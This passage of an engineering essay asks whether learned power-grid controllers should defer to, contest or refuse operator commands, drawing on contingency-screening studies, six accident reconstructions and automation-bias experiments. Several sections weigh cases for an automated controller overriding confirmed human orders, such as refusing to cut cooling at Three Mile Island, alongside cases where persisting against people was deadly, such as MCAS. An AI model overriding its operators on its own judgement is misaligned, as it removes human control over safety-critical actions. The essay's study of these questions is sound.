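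The factor also changed from 0.5 to 1 when the line opened. A controller that kept using the old value would predict 675 MW on the last line instead of 900 MW. Both figures are over the limit here, but if the lines had an emergency rating of 700 MW, the controller would have approved the order.

A simpler check on connections would also have passed the command. De Mol and colleagues limit their agents to topologies with "structural N-1 security", meaning that no single loss causes an automatic blackout. Two lines in service meet this standard because one remains if the other fails, but finding that the remaining line can't carry the load requires a flow calculation. On a 14-bus test grid, this restriction cuts the possible topologies from about 390 billion to about 330,000, which makes training much easier.

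The controller can now tell the operator that if either remaining line fails, the other will carry 900 MW against a rating of 500. It can also propose cutting the transfer to 500 MW before opening the line. The two remaining lines would then carry 250 MW each, and losing one would leave the other exactly at its rating. This cut requires generating 400 MW less on the sending side and 400 MW more on the receiving side. The operator can repeat the calculation on the control room's own simulator. A failed check gives the controller grounds to object, but which of the four responses is justified depends on more than the size of the overload.

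### How often fast screens miss a violation

The full calculation is fairly quick on a grid of modest size. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds per contingency on a 300-bus test grid, or roughly three seconds for all 268 contingencies. An operator who has just ordered a line opened can usually wait that long. The demand for faster methods comes from larger grids and from controllers that test hundreds of possible actions before choosing one.

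The standard shortcut is to apply the LODF formula to every contingency and run the full calculation only on those that look risky. Manoharan of EPRI tested this and several alternatives on a heavily stressed 1,354-bus grid.

| Screening method | Skipped contingencies that in fact violated a limit | Contingencies given the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| LODF screen | 33.5% | 1% |
| LODF screen with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
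| Threshold set on historical data | 67.1% | under 1% |
| Only the highest-scoring contingencies | 6.8% | 47% |
| Audited screen | 1.1% | 47% |

About 34 per cent of contingencies violated a limit, so the ones the LODF screen passed were hardly safer than ones picked at random. The safety margin made no difference because the formula predicted no overload for most of the missed cases. These figures show that the screen can fail badly on a congested grid, where it matters most, but not how often it fails in a real control room. Manoharan deliberately created congestion by scaling up demand and letting generation only partly follow, and no company would knowingly run a grid on which a third of contingencies cause overloads.

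The audited screen, Manoharan's own method, also runs the full calculation on a random sample of contingencies, regardless of what the formula predicts for them. The results show how far the formula can be trusted at that moment. The simplest version needs at least 15 sampled cases without a violation to accept a group of contingencies with 90 per cent confidence that no more than 15 per cent of them violate a limit. If the true rate were 15 per cent, the probability of finding no violations in 15 cases would be 0.85^15, or about 9 per cent.

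That guarantee concerns a rate, whereas the N-1 rule allows no violations. When Manoharan tightened the limit to 1 per cent, the method had to run every full calculation on the two smaller test grids and 76 per cent of them on the largest. The method therefore saves little computation in a check meant to find the one outage that makes a command dangerous.

The failure of the historical threshold matters especially for learned controllers, because a new controller can push the grid into states that the old data don't cover. Manoharan demonstrated this on the 300-bus grid with a cost-minimising program that did not account for N-1 security. Switching to it from conventional dispatch raised the share of violating contingencies from 30 to 61 per cent. The audited screen kept violations among the skipped contingencies to 4.3 per cent, but it had to run 84 per cent of the full calculations to do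 so. Nobody has yet repeated the test with a trained controller.

A neural network can also learn the power flow calculation itself. Rahman and Kekatos trained one on the normal topology of a synthetic 6,717-bus Texas grid, then reused it for outages. They represented a lost line as extra power at its two ends, much as in the derivation above, and fed the network's answer back into it until the answer converged, which took at most 20 rounds for every outage they tested. The mean squared error in voltage stayed below 0.3 per cent. When they put the predicted voltages back into the power flow equations, the power values were off by less than 6 per cent on average. The method was much faster than Newton-Raphson, but it ran on a graphics processor, while Newton-Raphson ran on an ordinary one.

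A model's average error doesn't show how many overloads it would miss. An error of a few per cent is harmless on a line at 60 per cent of its rating, but on a line at 98 per cent it can change whether the model predicts an overload. The contest that Leyli-abadi and colleagues ran in 2024 on a simulated grid of 118 substations scored accuracy, speed and consistency with physical laws, but not missed violations. The winning entry, from Arizona State University, used a neural network only for a first guess and then solved the equations, and was about eight times as fast as the conventional solver. An entry from the University of Toronto relied on learning alone and was about 12 times as fast, but it sometimes predicted power on disconnected lines, which makes it less reliable for an N-1 check, where lines are disconnected in simulation.

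Other models predict only which contingencies need attention. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) estimates the probability that each contingency constrains the grid and keeps those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer constraining contingencies but saves less computation. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) mentions specially structured networks that come with guarantees against missed violations. Rahman and Kekatos cite one such network, but it uses the same linear model as the LODF formula, so its guarantee would not extend to voltage.

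On this evidence, a controller that checks an operator's command should run the full calculation. A learned screen can still help by ranking the contingencies for calculation, so that a serious problem appears within the first second.

### What the full calculation leaves out

State estimation catches many bad readings because power flows have to balance, but it catches fewer where meters are sparse or where several have errors that are consistent with each other. An error in the topology can be worse. If the model shows a distant line as in service when it is out, every simulated loss sends some power down a route that doesn't exist, and the remaining lines look safer than they are.

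The LODF formula cannot detect voltage problems. Lines consume reactive power, which the grid needs to hold up its voltage, and their consumption grows with the square of the current. Moving 900 MW from two lines onto one therefore doubles the total consumption. The full equations include this effect, but the solver may fail to find an answer close to a voltage collapse, so a controller must not treat a missing answer as a pass.

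Even the full equations describe the grid only after it has settled following the loss, so they leave out the swings in the first seconds, when generators can fall out of step with each other. Engineers study these swings separately and often express the result as a cap on the total flow over a group of lines. If the cap for the three lines in the example were 800 MW, the original 900 MW would already be too much, even though it would pass a check against the 500 MW ratings.

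An N-1 check tests only the failures on its contingency list. If two of the three lines hang from the same towers, one collapsed tower removes both and puts 900 MW on the third, even before the operator does anything. A storm or wildfire can also take out two lines on separate towers. The grid still counts as secure unless the list includes the loss of both lines together.

The model also lacks any information the operator has received only by telephone, for example that a factory is about to shut down for the day or that firefighters need a line switched off before they can work beneath it.

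### Why an operator may accept the risk

Some apparent violations are within the rules. Rahman and Kekatos distinguish preventive security, in which the grid survives a loss with no adjustment, from corrective security, in which the operator has a plan and enough time to carry it out. The line that would jump to 925 MVA does not meet the preventive standard but can meet the corrective one. A controller that compared that flow only with the line's normal rating would flag something NERC allows.

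In other cases every alternative is worse. Suppose the transfer in the three-line example can't fall to 500 MW quickly except by cutting off 400 MW of customers, and the line has to be open for 20 minutes. If each of the other two lines fails once a year on average, the chance that either fails in that time is about 1 in 13,000. Many operators would take that chance rather than black out a town. NERC generally reserves pre-emptive load shedding for conditions in which the next loss could cause cascading or widespread instability. In a thunderstorm, though, both lines are far more likely to fail than on an ordinary day, so the yearly average understates the risk.

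Sometimes the operator's information changes the comparison. Suppose there is a fire under the first line, and smoke is likely to short-circuit it within minutes. The check finds that opening the line is dangerous and leaving it in service is safe, because the model doesn't include the fire. Once the operator marks the line as about to fail, both choices leave the same two lines carrying 450 MW each, so the controller no longer has a reason to object to opening it. Its warning about the 900 MW transfer still applies, and the operator should start reducing the transfer whether or not they open the line.

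## What happened when operators and automatic systems disagreed?

Investigators have reconstructed, minute by minute, the European disturbance of 4 November 2006 and five other accidents in which automatic equipment played a large part. The equipment ranged from relays and pumps to alarm software and cockpit systems, but none of it was a learned controller. The timelines still show when someone could have objected to an action, what evidence supported objecting, and whether there was time to consider the objection.

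### A power line, a cruise ship and a missing simulation

In September 2006 a German shipyard asked the grid company E.ON Netz to switch off the double-circuit 380-kilovolt Conneforde-Diele line so that a cruise ship could travel down the river Ems early on 5 November. E.ON Netz and its neighbours RWE and TenneT each ran an N-1 analysis and found their grids heavily loaded but secure. The shipyard then asked to move the switch-off three hours earlier, to 22:00 on 4 November. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's transmission companies, E.ON Netz agreed on 3 November but told its neighbours only at 19:00 the next day. By then it was too late to reduce power trades with the Netherlands, which the companies had planned to do for the original time.

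At about 21:30, E.ON Netz staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would stay N-1 secure. They opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. This moved more than 600 MW onto the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line between the E.ON Netz and RWE grids.

E.ON Netz's relay at the Landesbergen end of that line was set to trip at 3,000 amperes, and RWE's at the Wehrendorf end at 2,100. E.ON Netz said its operators didn't know about the lower figure, while RWE said it had last sent its settings in September 2003. At 21:41 RWE phoned to say that its safety limit for the line was 1,795 amperes, and it mentioned the relay settings in another call soon afterwards. E.ON Netz still saw no immediate need for redispatch, which German rules allowed only after cheaper measures such as switching had been tried.

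The current passed RWE's limit between 22:05 and 22:07, and at 22:08 RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's operators decided to connect two busbars at Landesbergen, which they expected to lower the current by about 80 amperes. They didn't simulate the step or discuss it with RWE. They connected the busbars at 22:10:11. The current rose by 67 amperes, and two seconds later the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line. Other lines then tripped, and within 20 seconds the European grid had split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

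UCTE did not count the busbar switching as a cause, because the grid was already insecure. Its simulations show that from 21:39 the loss of either of two other lines would have tripped Landesbergen-Wehrendorf immediately. The best time for a controller to object was therefore 21:38, when a delay would have done little more than hold up a ship. At 22:10 a simulation would have shown that connecting the busbars was a mistake, but there was no longer time for redispatch. Holding the command would have kept the line in service a little longer, but the operators would still have needed another remedy, possibly cutting off customers.

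The outcome would also have depended on whose data the controller had. With only E.ON Netz's relay settings, it would have used 3,000 amperes as the line's tripping limit. It would probably still have objected on other grounds, because UCTE identified lines inside E.ON Netz's grid where losing one circuit would overload the other, in some cases by more than the 25 per cent that company rules allowed for short periods. RWE had the correct setting of 2,100 amperes, but its own check at 21:30 left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid. If the controller had escalated by sending RWE the flows it predicted after each failure, RWE's staff could have compared them with that setting.

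### Cutting back the cooling at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light in the control room indicated that the valve's opening mechanism no longer had power. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

At Three Mile Island, the high-pressure injection pumps started automatically to replace water lost through a valve that had stuck open. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission* that this left much of the core uncovered for long periods and severely damaged it. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with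 the valve stuck open.

The operators acted as they did because they had been trained to hold the water at a set level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they feared that the system would fill completely. A full system has no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. Physics Today reported that the level reading was probably correct but was only part of the evidence. Pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant with the pumps running, and the operators should have inferred from this that water was escaping. They didn't realise their mistake for over four hours.

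The automatic system had started the pumps correctly, but it yielded to the operators without a warning. A controller that contested the command would have briefly kept the pumps at full flow and shown the falling pressure beside the high water level. The operators might well have confirmed the command anyway, because they believed that overfilling was the greater danger. But the mistake lasted long enough for a controller to repeat the warning as more evidence came in. Escalating to the plant's managers and engineers looks less promising, since the commission found that they also had difficulty working out what was happening.

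Of the six accidents, this is the one where refusing a confirmed command would most clearly have prevented the damage. But the case for refusal depends on the diagnosis being right. If a faulty pressure reading had started the pumps, a controller that refused to slow them could have caused the overfilling the operators feared.

### When the alarms stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on alarm software that had stopped working without their knowledge. They did not override an automatic system that was right.

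The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the alarm program stalled while processing an event shortly after 14:14. At 14:41 the server running it failed and a backup took over, but the stalled program was transferred too, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both server failures sent automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. The staff learned of the alarm problem only at 15:42. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh, and the pens on the paper charts kept drawing flat lines at the last value they had received.

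Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines tripped between 15:05 and 15:42 after touching overgrown trees. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so operators checking only for overloads would have found nothing wrong before the lines failed. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

People outside the control room noticed some of this. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a line that had tripped and come back. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant and the grid organisations PJM and MISO called later. A FirstEnergy employee told a frustrated MISO technician, "Our computer is not happy," according to a transcript quoted in the Southeast Missourian's *Federal hearings show confusion before blackout*.

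MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, also had computer trouble. Its state estimator, the program that builds the grid model for N-1 analysis, gave a bad result at 12:15. An analyst turned off the program's automatic runs, which were set for every five minutes, to find the fault. He or she corrected it but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. When staff discovered this at about 14:40, the program failed again because a line in southern Ohio had tripped and the model still showed it in service. When an engineer asked about the line, a MISO operator also said it was in service, and didn't phone PJM to check until about 15:29. Automatic analysis was fully restored at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable cascade began.

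The blackout covered an area with about 50 million people, according to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003). By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped it, and even that may have been too late. Silverstein, an investigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, thought this would have kept the blackout "a local Ohio problem".

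FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements after its alarms failed. A separate controller reading them directly could have detected the first line's loss at 15:05 and run an N-1 analysis. The task force's simulations show that the grid was no longer N-1 secure from that moment. But no operator had given a command for the controller to object to, so it would have had to raise the problem unprompted with people who had just discounted a neighbour's phone call, and perhaps ask them to black out part of Cleveland while their alarm list was empty. Escalating to MISO would have meant asking staff who couldn't run the analysis either.

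The task force notes that an alarm system can be set up to give an alarm when it fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. A learned controller also needs a failure alarm, or operators may read a lack of output as agreement. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. The computer staff's failure to check with the control room was one such omission.

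### Software that kept trying on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died. Its Boeing 737 MAX had a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air appeared too steep. The program relied on a single sensor for that angle, and the sensor was giving false readings. The pilots repeatedly used switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up, but each time the program paused for a few seconds and then pushed it down again. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS acted on another false reading.

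Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the automatic system, MCAS, malfunctioned, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The official report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), says that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control". It also faults the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida supplier. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors.

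The pilots could see that the aircraft kept doing something they didn't want, while MCAS had only one false reading. Their repeated corrections were strong evidence that the reading was wrong, but MCAS had no rule for using them. It could have yielded after the first correction or two and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. Contesting their corrections would have been worse than yielding, because the crew were already dealing with several other warnings and had little height to spare.

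Boeing said in its statement on the report that the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree and acts only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overpower it with the control column. A grid controller that switches equipment on its own needs a similar limit. If an operator reverses its action, the controller shouldn't repeat it a few minutes later on the same data.

### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

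On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that communicates with the equipment on nearby aircraft. When a collision threatens, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

The 757's TCAS warned its crew of traffic at 21:34:42 and told them to descend 14 seconds later, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. They began descending. The Tupolev's TCAS told its crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend at about the same time, and they followed the controller, according to SKYbrary. Both aircraft were descending when they collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

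The air traffic controller could see both aircraft on radar but not what TCAS had told their crews, so he didn't know he was sending the Tupolev the same way as the 757. He was working alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice that managers at the Swiss company Skyguide had tolerated for years. The Tupolev's crew had instructions from both the controller and TCAS, and no reliable way to tell which was better.

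The rules didn't clearly tell the pilots whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The German investigators, whose findings the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, called the regulations on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". DW reported that a document from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) already told pilots to follow the system, whereas Russian officials said that their pilots were expected to consider both instructions and decide for themselves. Albright writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules clearly put TCAS first, while ICAO's didn't specify which took priority. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee air traffic controller contradicted TCAS.

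Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if an air traffic controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the air traffic controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its instructions when one crew isn't following them.

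TCAS has priority over the air traffic controller for fairly specific reasons. Crews have only seconds to act, too few for anyone to contest or escalate. TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft, so its advice is safe only if neither crew does the opposite. The rule covers a single manoeuvre, after which the air traffic controller takes over again. It therefore gives little support to a general right for a learned grid controller to refuse commands. It is a better model for neighbouring grid companies whose learned controllers might try to clear the same overload in opposite ways. These companies should agree in advance whose action takes priority.

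### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 is relevant here mainly because of its speed. Deference was not the issue, since the published findings do not describe any operator overriding a correct warning or any machine blocking an operator's command.

Power on the grid had begun to oscillate shortly after noon. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, operators responded by reducing exports to France and connecting additional lines in southern Spain. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, says these measures followed an agreed French and Spanish protocol and damped the oscillations. The measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply more reactive power than they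 consume, but it stayed within the permitted range.

Spain's grid has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power to lower the voltage. Operators connect and disconnect them by hand, and had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and the operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW in the Granada area disconnected. They had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later, as high voltage tripped one group of plants after another. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic load shedding began but couldn't help, since disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage.

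ENTSO-E found that many factors contributed to the Iberian blackout. Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnect. Many of the generators' protection settings didn't meet the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Operators lacked a real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reported. The Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

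A controller that contested the measures against the oscillations would have opposed steps that worked and broke no voltage limit. Advice to reconnect the reactors earlier might have helped, but so might fixed automation that connects them whenever the voltage gets too high. Enlit World lists automatic activation of such equipment among the subjects of the recommendations, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the proposed solutions as deployable with existing technology. Unlike manual switching, automating the reactors would require someone to decide beforehand whether the operator or the automation gives way, for example when an operator disconnects a reactor to support a sagging voltage and the automation reconnects it.

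### Comparing the six cases

The last column of the table is a judgement about what might have helped, because investigators can simulate a different switching action but can't test whether a tired operator would have listened to an objection.

| Case | What the people in charge lacked | What the equipment did | What might have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 2006 | An N-1 calculation and the neighbour's relay setting | A relay tripped at its fixed limit | Contesting the first switching order, or escalating to RWE |
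| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The knowledge that a valve was stuck open | Started the cooling correctly, then yielded without a warning | Contesting repeatedly, or refusing to cut the flow |
| Ohio, 2003 | Working alarms, and the knowledge that they had failed | Stopped giving alarms without notice | An alarm for the failed alarms, then cutting off customers early |
| Lion Air, 2018 | An explanation of MCAS and how to stop it quickly | Repeated an action based on one faulty sensor | Yielding after the pilots' first corrections |
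| Überlingen, 2002 | A clear rule on whose order to follow | Gave the two crews compatible instructions | A priority rule known to both crews |
| Iberia, 2025 | Time, and a display of the reactive power shortfall | Disconnected generators on high voltage | Automatic voltage control and better protection settings |

Counting the rows won't show whether people or machines are right more often, because official investigations usually begin with something going wrong and so leave out most of the overrides that worked. If operators overrode an automatic system 1,000 times in a year, preventing damage 990 times and causing accidents 10 times, the accident reports would include only those 10.

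The evening before Flight 610, a different crew flew the same 737 MAX with the same fault. They cut power to the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. If the aircraft had then been properly repaired, few people outside the airline would have heard of that override.

Automatic systems also prevent accidents that few people hear about. A report by SUST, the Swiss accident investigation agency, describes a near miss in which an Air France crew climbed after receiving an instruction to descend. An alert from their collision-avoidance system made them notice the mistake, and they switched off the autopilot and descended quickly. The crew of the Lufthansa aircraft in their path followed their own system's instruction to climb.

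To learn how often its operators and its controller were each right, a grid company would have to log every disagreement, including those that ended harmlessly. Because it would see the result of only the action taken, it would also have to simulate the alternative.

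## How well do operators judge when automation does most of the work?

A company could use a log of past disagreements to measure how often its operators had been right, but only under the working conditions of that period. A controller that takes over most of the switching changes those conditions. Deferring to an operator makes sense because the command carries information, such as a fact from a phone call or a judgement built on years of similar problems. If the operator no longer follows the grid closely, the command may carry much less information.

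### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate a plant leave its operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator typically has to monitor the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Both jobs are harder for someone who no longer runs the plant by hand.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new output smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

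Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The grid operator in the earlier example, with a couple of minutes to use the only preventive remedy, would have to decide with very little information.

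Monitoring is harder than it looks, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller no longer can.

If a company installs a learned controller because it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge thought the operator could judge only whether the decisions seemed acceptable, and called this "an impossible task" where human judgement had not been good enough to make them.

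These effects may take a generation to appear. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. Grid companies are in a similar position now. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (2025), describe grid engineers who still look for remedies by hand and test them in simulation. Because today's operators have had this practice, a trial with them could overstate how well the same arrangement would work in 15 years.

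### Eighteen experiments with more and less automation

The terms "automation bias" and "situation awareness" recur in the experiments that followed. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output too readily. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing an overload because the controller raised no alert, and errors of commission, such as approving a substation split that the controller worked out from an outdated grid model. Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing, understanding what that implies, and anticipating what will happen next. People who have lost it are "out of the loop".

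Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of a step or also takes on later steps. The steps are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. By this measure, a program that picks a remedy for an overloaded line is more automated than one that only lists the overloads.

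Few of the original papers reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by result, and treated results as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where *C* is the number of pairs of conditions that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Three conditions make three pairs. If two pairs agree and one is reversed, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. It runs from −1 to +1.

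| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance while it worked and worse performance after it failed. This is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The results for workload and awareness are less consistent. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four, while awareness fell in five, rose in two and didn't change in four. Tau measures only how consistently a result rises or falls with automation, so a slight loss of performance counts the same as a disastrous one if both are statistically significant.

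The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed the situation with automation that also helped choose the action, with a tau of +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A plausible reason is that people who choose an action themselves have to think about the state of the system, so they are better prepared to continue alone. For a grid company, the dividing line would fall between a display of N-1 results and a program that recommends which breaker to open. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for a firm line there.

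Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used people experienced in the task.

### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four simulator studies from the Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme based in Norway. These studies used much more realistic settings.

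In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, which should have made it easy to lose track of what was happening. Plant experts searched the recordings and performance data and identified 17 probable cases of an operator being out of the loop. Even so, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur.

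Another study, run in 2002 on a simulator belonging to the French company EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. It deserves less weight because the presentation reporting it describes the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic test procedures in a simulator of the whole plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The experiment did not show the expected changes in workload or in how well crews handled failures.

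The most obvious difference from the laboratory experiments was that the participants were licensed operators, who know the plant well and work in crews, so one can notice what another has missed. Their tasks were also more complicated. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning endorse the view that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind. If so, laboratory results might not apply to complex systems at all.

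Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself fails or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, a plant valve failed to close while the procedure software kept working. Working software could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

They also disputed the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were at the time. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so a real difference in failure handling might not have reached statistical significance. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so failure handling couldn't be compared with it. When the operators rated their own difficulties with being out of the loop, their answers did follow the lumberjack pattern.

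Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that they were still sceptical and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces.

The objection about what failed matters most for deference. The nuclear experiment suggests that skilled operators could still follow events and give sensible commands if a line tripped while a learned controller was working properly. But an operator's independent judgement is most valuable when the controller is wrong, for example because its grid model shows a line in service that is actually out. The experiment didn't test that situation. The laboratory experiments came closer, but they mostly used students and often switched the automation off completely, which is easier to recognise than confident advice based on a wrong model.

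There is no good reason to assume that operators' judgement collapses as automation increases, but too little evidence exists to rely on their judgement when the automation is misleading. Researchers could learn more by giving experienced grid operators a controller that is usually right, feeding the controller a plausible topology error, and recording whether the operators notice the error before acting on the controller's advice.

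### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented recent experiment on AI advice in a control room. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin had 47 graduate students of chemical engineering run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each student took part in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes, in which a tank lost pressure or a reactor risked overheating. All the students had an alarm list and written procedures on screen, and about half also had a box of AI suggestions.

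A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and selected the relevant steps. When a step required an exact setting, such as a nitrogen flow rate, a reinforcement learning agent proposed one. The software displayed the agent's number only if it fell within the range the probabilistic model recommended. Otherwise, it displayed only the range. Participants who wanted to follow a suggestion had to acknowledge it first.

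The group with AI reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the prescribed settings, had fewer alarms and reported less workload. It scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the findings. Plant outcomes, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues show most of these differences as normalised averages on a chart, so their practical size is hard to judge.

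The advantage shrank when a second critical alarm arrived and alarms began to pile up, as the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. Following the agent's advice precisely meant making constant adjustments while dealing with everything else. Abbas and colleagues suggest either full automation or manual handling for such periods. Whichever a company chooses, deferring to the operator is awkward, because the controller gives the most advice when the operator is least able to evaluate it.

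Trust was not a reliable sign of good judgement either. One participant who ignored the AI and then failed gave it a higher trust score than one who had used it, perhaps because the failure made its advice look better in hindsight. Participants with more industry experience tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least tended to follow the AI. Only a few individuals were compared, but if the pattern holds, the people most likely to take bad advice are those least able to detect it.

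The experiment also produced a possible way to tell when an operator is struggling. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a sequence of observations, to records of the plant, the alarms and participants' clicks. During the alarm overflow, it identified with 95.8 per cent accuracy the participants who would fail, often well in advance. A controller could use such a signal to decide how much weight to give an operator's confirmation. But the researchers tuned the model on this experiment's data, and experienced operators might show quite different signs of trouble from students.

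Abbas and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hsieh and others (2012) with 32 graduate students. A system for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant cut both errors and decision time by 25 per cent.

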